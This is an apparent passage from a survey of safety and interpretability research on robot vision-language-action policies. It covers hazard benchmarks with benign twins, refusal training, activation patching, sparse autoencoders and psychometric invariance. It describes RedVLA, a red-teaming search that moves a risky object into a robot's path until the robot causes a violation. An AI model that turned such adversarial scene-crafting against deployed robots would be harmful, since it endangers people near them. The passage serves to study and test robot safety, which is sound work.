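A robot that drops everything it picks up looks perfectly safe on a test that counts only completed accidents, because it never manages to put a phone on a hot stove. AgentHarm used benign twins to expose this problem in software agents, and *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does the same for robot movements. In one pair, the robot has to put a power bank on a tray in one task and on a cooktop in the other. The layout and movement are much the same, but only the cooktop task is dangerous. The benchmark has 51 scenarios covering seven kinds of hazard, and the main experiments use ten pairs in simulation.

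HazardArena also divides each rollout into stages. The robot attempts a task when its gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object. It commits when it reaches a position from which completion is imminent, even if it then drops the object. Each stage counts only after the one before, so

completion rate ≤ commitment rate ≤ attempt rate

A policy that refuses may approach the object but will not carry out the task, while a clumsy one may attempt it and fail. Chen and colleagues trained four policies on safe demonstrations only. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones. For two of the policies, the team then added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot approaches a hazard and returns to its starting position.

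| Policy | Training | Safe tasks completed | Hazards completed | Hazards committed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | safe only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter | with refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0 | safe only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0 | with refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |

π0 with safe-only training completed about a third of the hazards but committed to 61% of them. It also completed only 36% of the safe tasks, so many of the hazards it didn't complete were probably failed attempts. Counting commitments instead of completions can also change which policy looks safer. On a task that involves inserting something into an electrical outlet, the policy NORA completed slightly fewer hazards than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but committed to many more (62% against 46%).

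Policies trained only on safe demonstrations unsurprisingly don't refuse, since nothing in that training taught them to. The result matters because developers might hope that a VLA gets its caution from the language model inside it. Refusal training reduced failures, but the refusal demonstrations came from the same scenario templates as the tests. The remaining failures were mostly on twins that are easy to confuse, such as handing a safe or a dangerous object to a baby. As with classifiers trained on HateCheck, a low failure rate after such training is weak evidence about how a policy will handle new kinds of hazard.

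### Ordinary instructions in dangerous scenes

A robot can also do harm while following a harmless instruction. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) leaves the instruction unchanged and adds one risky object to a LIBERO scene. It records where the robot moves and grasps in the original scene, then places the object there while keeping the task possible. If the robot avoids harm, it shifts the object about a centimetre toward the path the gripper took and tries again, up to ten times. The robot can see the object and could go around it, whereas many attacks on driving systems mislead the camera.

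The search caused the intended violation in 64.9% of cases for OpenVLA and 95.5% for π0.5. The π0.5 model also finished its original task in 62.1% of the altered scenes, so in many rollouts it must have done both, and an evaluator who looked only at task success would have missed the violation.

The search keeps moving the object until something goes wrong, so these figures are not accident rates for an ordinary kitchen. When Zhang and colleagues replayed scenes they had tuned on π0.5, a single attempt by the same policy caused the violation 59.3% of the time, and at least one of five attempts did so 87.7% of the time. The search is better suited to finding dangerous arrangements than to estimating how often they cause harm.

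Zhang and colleagues also report a trade-off between performance and safety. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds on 97.1% of the original tasks, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA, but its violation rate is 25.6 percentage points higher. OpenVLA may commit fewer violations largely because it is less capable. It did especially well at avoiding violations that require several events in the right order, and the researchers suggest this is because it performs poorly on ordinary tasks. Without a matching safe task that needs the same movements, the test can't show whether a model avoided a violation through caution or inability.

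### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

Asking a model about a danger is cheaper and safer than letting it control a robot near one. In Google DeepMind's first ASIMOV benchmark, from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a model is given a description of a situation, sometimes with a picture, and judges whether an instruction is desirable. The benchmark compares its answers with people's. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues extended this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) with ASIMOV-2.0, which uses text and generated video to test whether models recognise risks of injury, and images to test whether they respect the limits of a particular robot, such as the weight it can lift.

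A question-and-answer safety test can cover rare accidents that nobody would stage with a real robot. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for regulating robots, every leading model of 2025 broke the physical constraints in ASIMOV-2.0 at least 30% of the time. A model that answers wrongly may well be unsafe to put in charge of a robot, but a right answer is less informative because the part of a vision-language-action model (VLA) that produces movements may not use the knowledge behind the answer.

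HazardArena offers indirect evidence of this gap. Chen and colleagues used a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to judge each scene before the robot committed to an action. It recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, including kinds of hazardous action that the policies had carried out. But the judge was not the language model inside those policies, so the experiment doesn't prove that the policies detected the danger and acted anyway. The judge also missed every hazard to property, such as throwing away valuables, and wrongly flagged a third of the safe scenes in the fire category.

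Text answers are more relevant when the model's job is to supervise. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans a task and directs a separate vision-language-action model that moves the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether this supervisor refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is unsure. The supervisor has to make these decisions in use, so the test is closer to its job than a quiz about injuries. However, the test doesn't measure what the robot does after the supervisor approves a movement. The model's official description, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), reports significant gains on safety benchmarks but also tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

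### A danger score that followed its captions

Some researchers use vision-language models to produce a safety score at every moment, which can then help to train a policy. One common design uses CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a caption. The designer writes some captions about safe situations and some about dangerous ones, and computes

m = (average similarity to safe captions) − (average similarity to danger captions)

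A fall in the score m is supposed to mean that danger is approaching. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, tested this in a simulated car race. They used eight captions, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", and policies that never received the score. Across 130 collisions, m began to fall about twenty steps before contact, as it should if it detects hazards.

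A hazard detector should also react most strongly when the hazard is close, but the score fell by 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away and by 0.34, not clearly different from zero, when it was near. Tetteh and Fleming then changed the captions and rescored the same images. Before a collision, similarity to the safe captions fell by 0.53 standard deviations, and similarity to negated versions of those captions fell by 0.51. Similarity to captions about unrelated scenes rose.

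The captions all described a car on a racetrack or a similar scene, so the score seems to have measured mainly how much the picture looked like that scene. When a car drifts out of line, the picture looks less like the scene, and the car is also more likely to crash soon. The score therefore did give some warning of a crash, but the warning could disappear with a different camera or different captions. In the race, only the driver's view gave a clear warning.

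A safety score can fail to detect hazards even when using it in training appears to make a robot safer. In a separate driving simulator, Tetteh and Fleming added a bonus based on the score to the training reward, and the rate of catastrophic failures was 19.2%, compared with 28.1% without a bonus. When they replaced the score with a constant, the rate was 17.6%. The experiment was too small to show that the two versions work equally well, but a constant carries no information about hazards, so an apparent safety gain needn't come from detecting them.

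All of this evidence comes from simulated vehicles and a few scoring models, not from robot arms. With a larger version of CLIP, similarity to the danger captions did rise before contact, but Tetteh and Fleming did not test whether that version was responding to the hazard itself. An evaluator who wants to use a similar score on a robot can repeat their checks with little effort, since negating a caption requires no new rollouts.

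### Simulation and hardware

A simulator can run thousands of rollouts, move an object by an exact distance and record exactly when a robot commits to a hazardous action. Its results are useful only if they help predict how real robots behave. *Colosseum V2* compared simulation with hardware on five tasks and found that simulation did not accurately predict success rates on hardware, but did capture the overall pattern of which changes reduced performance more. This supports using simulation to find weaknesses, but not to promise a customer a particular success rate.

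Chen and colleagues repeated part of HazardArena on a Franka Panda, a robot arm common in research, with 100 trials for each condition. After safe-only training, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. In simulation, with a different mix of tasks, the figures were 36% and 33%. Refusal training lowered the completion rate for hazardous tasks to 0.4% on the real arm and 4% in simulation, so the main finding also held on the real arm.

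The agreement was weaker for individual tasks. In simulation, refusal training handled some hazards poorly, including handing a dangerous object to a baby, but on the real arm it reduced completions of that task from 82 in 100 to none. Zero completions in 100 trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The hardware check in *RedVLA* was smaller, with ten trials per task and violations in more than 80% of them. Nine violations in ten trials would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 56% to almost 100%.

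Hardware tests of dangerous tasks also use stand-ins. Chen and colleagues replaced the baby with a soft mannequin and the other hazards with harmless substitutes, while an operator stood by with an emergency stop. They therefore had to assume that the policy would treat the mannequin as it would a real baby. This is plausible for a policy that does not distinguish safe from dangerous objects, but less certain for one that has learned to refuse when it detects a baby.

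Ordinary software faults can also make simulator results misleading. Tetteh and Fleming found that one evaluation setup silently reused training scenes as test scenes, so a request for scene 10,007 loaded scene 7. Traffic changed at every reset, so two policies meant to face the same situation faced different ones. Some rollouts that should have been identical also differed between groups of computers. They caught this by replaying stored rollouts and rejecting any that did not match exactly.

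## Interpretability methods applied to robot policies

Behavioural tests can show that a robot misses a bowl after someone moves it, but not what went wrong inside the policy. To find out, researchers have borrowed two methods from work on language models. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Researchers have also used it to test whether the chess program Leela looks ahead. A sparse autoencoder represents activations using a small number of active features, which researchers hope to interpret one at a time.

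### How the methods work on language models

Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". A researcher runs both sentences and saves the activations. She then runs the Colosseum sentence again, but replaces the activations a at one layer with those from the Eiffel Tower sentence. If M is a measure of the output, such as the probability of "Paris", then

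effect of the patch = M(second sentence, with a from the first) − M(second sentence)

A large effect means that this layer's activations carry information that changes the answer. Each layer and position needs its own run, so researchers often estimate the effect instead:

estimated effect = (a from the first − a from the second) · ∇M

Here ∇M is the gradient, which measures how quickly M changes with each activation in the second run. This shortcut, called attribution patching, assumes that M changes roughly linearly between the two sets of activations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared it with real patches in two robot policies. The estimates were close for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 but unreliable for π0.5, so checking the shortcut on the first policy would not have justified using it on the second.

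A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two steps, which *Llama Scope* (2024) writes as

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

A sparse autoencoder turns a list of activations x into a usually much longer list of features f, using ReLU to set negative values to zero. It then rebuilds the activations as x̂. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most features at zero, either by penalising active features or by allowing only the k largest to be nonzero. Papers such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to language models. Researchers can name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, then change its value and read what the model writes.

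The reconstructed activations x̂ are almost never exact. *RAVEL* (2024) points out that the conversion is reversible only if the reconstruction error is zero. Anyone who puts x̂ back into a network therefore assumes that the remaining error does not matter.

### What changes in a robot policy

A VLA outputs movements, so researchers have no output text to help them name a feature. A feature that activates as the gripper closes might represent the grasp, the height of the hand or the time since the task began. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, add that testing a feature requires resource-intensive rollouts.

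VLAs also differ more in their internal design, so patching "layer 16" in π0.5 is a different experiment from patching it in OpenVLA. In π0.5, a vision-language model reads the camera images and the instruction, and a separate network, the action expert, produces 50 successive actions at a time. The expert starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps, a process called flow matching. OpenVLA has no separate expert and outputs each action as seven tokens, each selecting one of 256 values.

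The robot's movements then change what its cameras see. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes this closed loop as

ẋ = f₀(x) + Σ uᵢfᵢ(x), o = h(x)

where x is the physical state of the scene and ẋ its rate of change, the uᵢ are the policy's commands, and o is what the policy observes. A simpler calculation shows why the loop matters. Suppose an edit adds an error ε to the robot's position at each step, and the loop multiplies any existing deviation by g. After T steps the total deviation is

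ε(gᵀ − 1) / (g − 1)

Suppose a robot starts with no deviation from its intended path, and each step multiplies the existing deviation by g and adds a reconstruction error of ε. If the policy corrects its mistakes, with g = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 10ε, but if it slightly amplifies them, with g = 1.05, the deviation reaches about 2,610ε after 100 steps. A researcher therefore can't tell from the size of the reconstruction error alone whether the robot will still finish its task.

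### Accurate reconstructions and failed rollouts

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five vision-language-action models and ran over 420,000 rollouts. They trained some SAEs on each action token separately and others on the average over all the action tokens. In one set of tests, they replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction while the robot worked.

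Reconstructing the activations of π0.5's action expert with averaging across tokens kept more than 95% of their variance but reduced success on the simulated LIBERO tasks from 89.9% to 3.3%. Processing each token separately reduced success less, to 81.3%.

To see how this can happen, write the activation of action token i as the average plus a deviation:

hᵢ = h̄ + dᵢ

Averaging replaces all 50 tokens with their mean, h̄, and discards each token's deviation from it, dᵢ. If the deviations make up only 4% of the variance, the reconstruction can still score 96%, and a score computed on the averages alone would not reflect the loss at all. But Grant and colleagues found that averaging removed the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

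| Policy | Success without an SAE | Each token separately | Averaged over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

The effect of averaging depends partly on how researchers put the reconstruction back, so the table alone doesn't establish that some designs need differences between tokens and others don't. When Grant and colleagues added the SAE's change to the original activations instead of replacing them, success with averaging rose from 0% to 73.3% in a matched test on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% on GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA. They did not report this test for π0.5. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which procedure produced the averaged results for X-VLA and GR00T, so those results are weak evidence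 that the two designs tolerate averaging.

A third kind of SAE, trained to give successive moments similar features, failed in much the same way. For X-VLA, it kept at least 97% of the variance, but the success rate fell to 23.5%.

Jin and colleagues found an even sharper contrast on the original OpenVLA, which succeeded in 68% of rollouts without an SAE. With an SAE at one middle layer, the success rate fell to zero, even though the reconstruction kept 99.9% of the variance. Of the four layers they tested, the last reached a success rate of 34.8% and the others at most 0.2%. π0.5's success rate stayed at 95% or above at every layer they tested.

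They attribute the difference to OpenVLA limiting each token to 256 possible values. A small error can push a token to the wrong value, which then affects the tokens that follow. In failed rollouts, the robot typically almost stopped moving. The camera then kept showing the same scene, so nothing prompted the robot to start again. Because of results like these, Jin and colleagues chose which layers to study further based on how often the robot succeeded with the reconstruction in place.

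### Injecting one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues also extended activation patching to whole rollouts. They recorded a policy's activations during task A, then ran the policy in the scene for task B, overwriting its activations at every step with the recorded ones. They reasoned that a policy with a general concept of the task would adapt to the new scene, while one that had memorised positions would repeat its movements from task A.

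They report that π0.5 followed task A's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, against 52.1% of 720 episodes for SmolVLA, a much smaller policy. These figures are override rates. For most policies, they compared the direction of the robot's action a at each step with the action recorded for each task:

Δ = cos(a, action in A) − cos(a, action in B)

A cosine of 1 means that two actions point the same way. If Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05, the step counts as a tie. The main override rate leaves ties out:

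override rate = P(Δ > 0.05, given that |Δ| > 0.05)

A second version counts every step and tests only whether Δ is above zero. The choice of version makes little difference for π0.5 but a large one for X-VLA.

| Policy | Share of ties | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20.9% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 60.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |

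A tie can occur because both tasks begin with the same movement or because the robot is following neither task. X-VLA's 99.8% is the share of clear resemblances that were to task A, not the share of its total time spent repeating task A.

The results also depend on how movement is measured. GR00T N1.5 had an override rate of 57.0% when Grant and colleagues compared its actions, but 6.7% when they compared hand velocity and included ties. For π0.5, they also compared the shapes of complete paths in 338 episodes. The path was closer to task A in 87.0% of all episodes, but in only 45.8% of those from the longest tasks.

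An override rate near 50% can occur even when the robot follows neither task, because its behavior will be slightly closer to each about half the time. Injecting random numbers of the same size into π0.5 gave a rate of 45.5%. SmolVLA's 52.1% is harder still to interpret, because it appears to average two experiments. Injecting activations into its action expert gave 78.6%, and injecting them into its vision-language part gave 25.6%. The 99.6% for π0.5 came from its action expert, so SmolVLA's 78.6% is the closer comparison.

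Even that comparison is uneven, because the researchers could overwrite only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA, whose software does not run its layers in the usual way. Other activations from the current scene continued through the network. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its design, but the weaker intervention could also explain some of it.

### What the injection can establish

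The result for π0.5 is less surprising given that the injection overwrote the last two of its action expert's 18 layers with recorded activations for every action token. No later layer could combine these activations with the new scene. They already contained the result of locating objects in the old scene, so even a policy that located objects perfectly would repeat the old movement under this test.

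The random numbers at the start of flow matching add another complication that has no counterpart in ordinary text patching. If a researcher overwrites the expert's activations at every refinement step, the expert cannot correct for the new random numbers. Its output is then

action = recorded action + (new noise − old noise)

When Grant and colleagues reused the original noise in simulation, π0.5 reproduced the recorded action exactly. With new noise, the errors were 2.18 and 3.73, both larger than the action itself, which had a size of 1.03. Their main simulations used new noise, but the override rate was still high because it compares directions over a whole episode. The noise would matter more in a study that measured exact positions.

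Other controls suggest that the injection does more than disturb the policy. When old and new activations were mixed in equal parts, 34 of 35 episodes followed task A, compared with 4 of 35 when only a quarter were old. Shuffling the order of the recorded steps lowered the override rate only from 100% to 87.0%. An exact replay should depend on the order of its steps, so much of the effect may be a general pull towards task A's movements or locations.

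### Tests on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, after training π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. The model succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary trials. They then swapped activations between two tasks (putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks), this time reusing the earlier noise.

| Condition | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
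|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random numbers of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight trials that did not end with the injected toy task, the arm still reached for the toy first and changed course only after failing to grip it. The effect therefore also occurs outside the simulator, although the test covers only one policy and one pair of tasks.

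In a further 50 trials, the object was 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. Under injection, the arm went to the old position every time and grasped nothing. When two blocks were swapped, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

Without injection, the same policy reached the moved object, which limits the paper's conclusion that fine-tuned VLAs learn movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. On the real arm, the recorded activations specified a fixed position, but the policy could produce new activations when it saw the object somewhere else. Tests that move objects without injection give better evidence that policies depend on fixed positions. In such tests on LIBERO, small displacements made policies fail.

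### Asking for a different object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, used a simpler intervention that does not modify the network. They kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and changed only the object in the instruction. If the usual instruction was to put the ketchup in the basket, they asked for the milk, which was also in view and within reach. They tested two VLAs and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change.

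"Went for" in the table means that the robot made a committed approach or tried to handle the object.

| Setting and policy | Went for new object | Completed new task | Went for old object | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation: GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation: FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation: LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
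| Real robot: π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot: GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

In simulation, the four policies went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Each scene held six objects, so choosing at random would have picked the requested one about 17% of the time, more often than any of the policies did. The policies could handle the objects, so poor manipulation does not explain the result.

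The policies did respond to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success on the original version of these tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. Changing the requested object also changed the actions the network computed at intermediate layers, but did not reliably direct them towards the new object.

Linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 identified the newly requested object almost perfectly. In the earlier experiments on verb tense, networks encoded information that they did not need. A robot choosing between ketchup and milk does need the name of the object, so these results show that a policy can fail to use encoded information even when the right action depends on it.

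The probes are the weaker part of the evidence. They read activations from the words of the instruction, including the object's name, so a probe could succeed by detecting the word "milk". Their accuracy was also nearly perfect before the policies' final robot training, and the probe dataset had only 60 simulated and 36 real combinations of scene and object. High accuracy shows that those activations still contained information about the name, but not that the policy had connected the name with the carton on the table.

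Jiang and colleagues looked for that connection in the network's attention, which controls how much each token draws on the others. In one example, they changed the requested item from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but attention from the words "barbecue sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce. They do not claim that this caused the failure.

Policies may also respond differently to different kinds of words. Wulff and Cangelosi found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 responded little to names of objects absent from the scene, but strongly when "left" was changed to "right". They compared predicted actions with recorded demonstrations and ran no rollouts, so they could measure whether a word influenced the prediction but not whether the robot would have followed it.

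### Studies that steered policies successfully

Other researchers have changed what robots do by editing activations. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) altered a robot's speed and lifting height by fixing the values of selected neurons. According to Grant and colleagues, Swann and others used SAE features to influence which object a real robot running π0.5 picked up when the instruction was empty.

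*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a probe as part of a controller. Suppose a linear probe estimates the height of the gripper as w·h + b, where h is the average activation over the tokens, and the operator wants the estimate to stay within a range. If it falls outside, the smallest correction is

u = w(ξ − w·h − b) / ‖w‖²

where ξ is the nearer end of the range. The controller adds u to every token. If the estimate is already within the range, it adds nothing. This design makes small edits, but it inherits the probe's mistakes. If the probe has learned to read something that usually accompanies height, the controller will change that instead. Grant and colleagues report that the method did change both the grasp and the choice of object in π0.5.

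Jin and colleagues changed how a robot moved without making it fail its task. When they multiplied one feature in π0.5's action expert by 1.5, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average. Doing the same to another feature in a second task raised the average lift by 7.2 centimetres. The robot succeeded in all 50 of these trials. One of the two features came from the randomly chosen comparison group, so their procedure for finding important features does not fully account for the results.

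Researchers also tested features by setting them to zero. In π0.5's action expert, removing a single highly ranked feature usually reduced the success rate from 96.4% to almost zero, while removing one from the vision-language part barely changed it. Removing features selected for one task typically harmed other tasks nearly as much. A fall in success therefore shows that the robot needs a feature to move, but is poor evidence that the feature represents the event a researcher has matched it to.

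On a real robot, scaling features changed how closely the arm approached the pile of chips, red or yellow, named in the instruction. Suppressing the features had the clearest effect, moving the arm away from the correct pile. Jin and colleagues could not reliably control which colour the arm approached, and they limited the strength of the edits because stronger ones might have caused dangerous movements.

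Grant and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a policy contains a usable goal. In scenes with several possible tasks, they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, and π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes. Adding a single direction to the activations of its vision-language part raised this to 113. A random direction gave 6, and the real instruction gave 139. Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T but not on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part.

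This is consistent with the target swaps. Steering the height of a lift leaves the task unchanged. The goal edits supplied a goal where the instruction gave none, and Grant and colleagues computed them from runs in the same scene with the real instruction, so the policy could already do the tasks. Jiang and colleagues asked for one object in a scene that the policy associated with a different object. A goal signal could be strong enough to determine the task when nothing competes with it, but too weak to override what the policy associates with a familiar scene.

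### Training data in which the scene gives away the task

That kind of association is easy to learn from LIBERO. In its object tasks, each training scene is paired with one object to pick up, so a policy can succeed without reading the instruction. In its goal tasks, several goals share a scene, and only the instruction distinguishes them. When Grant and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, it still completed 96% of the object tasks but only 12% of the goal tasks, down from 98% with the correct instruction. The network design was the same in both cases, which suggests that policies rely on language when their training data make it necessary.

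The policy's internal activations support the same conclusion. Jiang and colleagues compared π0.5 before and after its final training on LIBERO. Before this training, activations tended to group by requested object, whatever the scene. Afterwards, activations in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. They found a similar shift in data from the real robot. The comparison does not prove that the shift caused the wrong choices, and they did not test whether the earlier version would have followed a changed request.

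The variety of the training data seems to matter more than the amount. Grant and colleagues retrained π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations of the same goal tasks, and the policy followed the injected task in all 54 episodes at each dataset size. More demonstrations of the same tasks gave the policy no new training signal for separating the goal from the scene.

They predict that more varied training would make policies harder to override, and they cite feature-level evidence from Swann and others. But injection into the last two layers may be the wrong test, since it should also control the output of a broadly trained policy. Changing the requested object and moving the objects, without injection, would be more informative.

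None of these experiments compares a broadly trained policy with a narrowly trained one on the same requests. π0.7, a successor to π0.5 with more varied training, reportedly has abilities that its developers did not directly train. Grant and colleagues leave open whether these abilities come from combining skills in new ways or from a larger stock of memorised movements. The failures are well established for policies adapted to a few familiar scenes. A workshop with a few hundred demonstrations of its own would probably train its policy the same way.

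## Checks a borrowed evaluation needs before its scores count

Suppose a company has a chat model that did well on a test of recognising household hazards, and now wants the model to run a kitchen robot. Most of the test questions state the hazard in words, such as a pan of oil on a lit stove, and the rest show it only in a picture. In a kitchen, the robot will mostly rely on its cameras. Using the score to judge the robot changes what the score is taken to mean more than it widens the range of situations the score covers, so the company needs new reasons to trust it. Psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities and traits, and causal inference, the study of how to work out causes from data, offer ways to find those reasons.

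### When equal scores mean equal ability

Psychometricians assume that each question on a test reflects something they can't observe directly, such as extraversion or, here, the ability to notice danger. A simple model of question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where Xᵢ is the score on the question, ξ is the hidden ability and εᵢ is noise. The loading λᵢ is how steeply the score rises with ability, and the intercept αᵢ is the expected score when ξ is zero.

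A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use William Meredith's 1993 definition:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here F is the distribution of scores and g is the group. For the company, the groups are chat models and kitchen robots. Psychometricians usually check for invariance in three steps, each stricter than the last.

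| Level | What has to match between groups | What a tester may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions measure the same traits | No scores yet |
| Metric | The loadings too | How scores relate to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts too | Average scores |

If the configural level fails, scores on the scale can't be compared at all, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, which examines a depression questionnaire. With metric invariance, a one-unit rise in the trait means the same in each group, so researchers can compare covariances and regression coefficients (*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*). They can attribute a difference in average scores to the trait itself only with scalar invariance (*Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale*).

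Suppose the hazard score is 50 + 10ξ for chat models but 30 + 10ξ for robots, where ξ is ability, because the marking program misreads some of the robots' short replies. If a chat model and a robot both have an ability of 3, the chat model scores 80 and the robot scores 60. The loading is 10 in both groups, so the company could still study whether each extra ten points goes with fewer accidents in each group. But it would be wrong to conclude from the robot's lower score that it notices fewer hazards.

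The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contains 18 guidelines for moving a test to a new language or culture. The Commission asks adapters to check beforehand that the trait being tested means much the same thing in the new population, to pilot the new version, and to collect statistical evidence that the versions are equivalent. It also advises testers to compare scores between populations only as far as the established level of invariance allows. The company would first have to ask whether noticing a hazard in a question and noticing one while carrying a hot pan are the same ability.

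### Human questionnaires given to language models

Attempts to establish invariance between people and language models have mostly failed at an early step. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) stopped before comparing loadings because no human model of personality fitted any language model's answers acceptably. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes another 2023 study, in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. Their answers still scored well on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistent a scale's questions are with one another.

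Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, worked out how this can happen. They gave 56 models a set of personality and risk tests that large samples of people had also taken. Many such tests include reverse-keyed questions. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises a neuroticism score, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. They wrote the answer of respondent i to question j as

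xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the trait, and kⱼ is +1 for an ordinary question and −1 for a reversed one. The bias bᵢ is a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the question says. The trait pushes answers to the two kinds of question in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between respondents' average answers to the two kinds, the bias accounts for a share

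(1 + ρ) / 2

of the stable differences between respondents. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, which gives shares of 9% and 84%. Over five personality traits, the range was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. Five of the models gave the same number in reply to all 300 questions.

The bias also explains the high consistency scores. On tests with few or no reversed questions, the models' alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced tests, the answers were barely consistent with one another. Commercial models were less biased than open ones, but size made little difference among the open models.

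A hazard test in which every scene contains a hazard has the same weakness, because a model that always reports danger gets full marks. Adding safe scenes can reveal this, as reverse-keyed questions do in a personality test, but only if the evaluator scores the safe and hazardous scenes separately. A combined score can hide the problem, as Sühr and colleagues point out for personality tests. Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point scale every time and half the questions are reverse-keyed. It scores 4 on the regular questions and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3, which is within the range of 2.89 to 3.66 that they quote for average human scores.

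Invariance can also fail between versions of one test taken by the same models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, studied how 102 models answered 250 mathematics problems in each of 11 languages. They modelled the chance of a right answer as

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the languages' rankings of the problems agreed at 0.526 for difficulty but only 0.185 for discrimination. Discrimination plays the part of a loading, so translation disturbed the property that metric invariance depends on.

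Dhar and colleagues traced the instability to particular questions. They used questions whose difficulty rank was stable across languages as anchors to correct for some languages being harder overall, then looked for questions that still became unusually hard or easy in some languages. The company could do the same with hazards. If its model recognises fires equally well in words and pictures, fires can serve as anchors, and a spill that becomes much harder to recognise in a picture needs separate investigation.

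Some researchers think requiring strict invariance is too demanding. *GYROval* (2026), a test of language models' cultural values, notes that Welzel, who created the human survey index it uses, rejects the requirement. It also cites an analysis of people's responses in which only one component of that index was invariant between countries. This is a fair reason not to hold machines to a standard that human surveys fail. But it doesn't justify a comparison of averages like the one between 80 and 60, where the difference came entirely from the marking.

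### Reweighting a score for a new mix of cases

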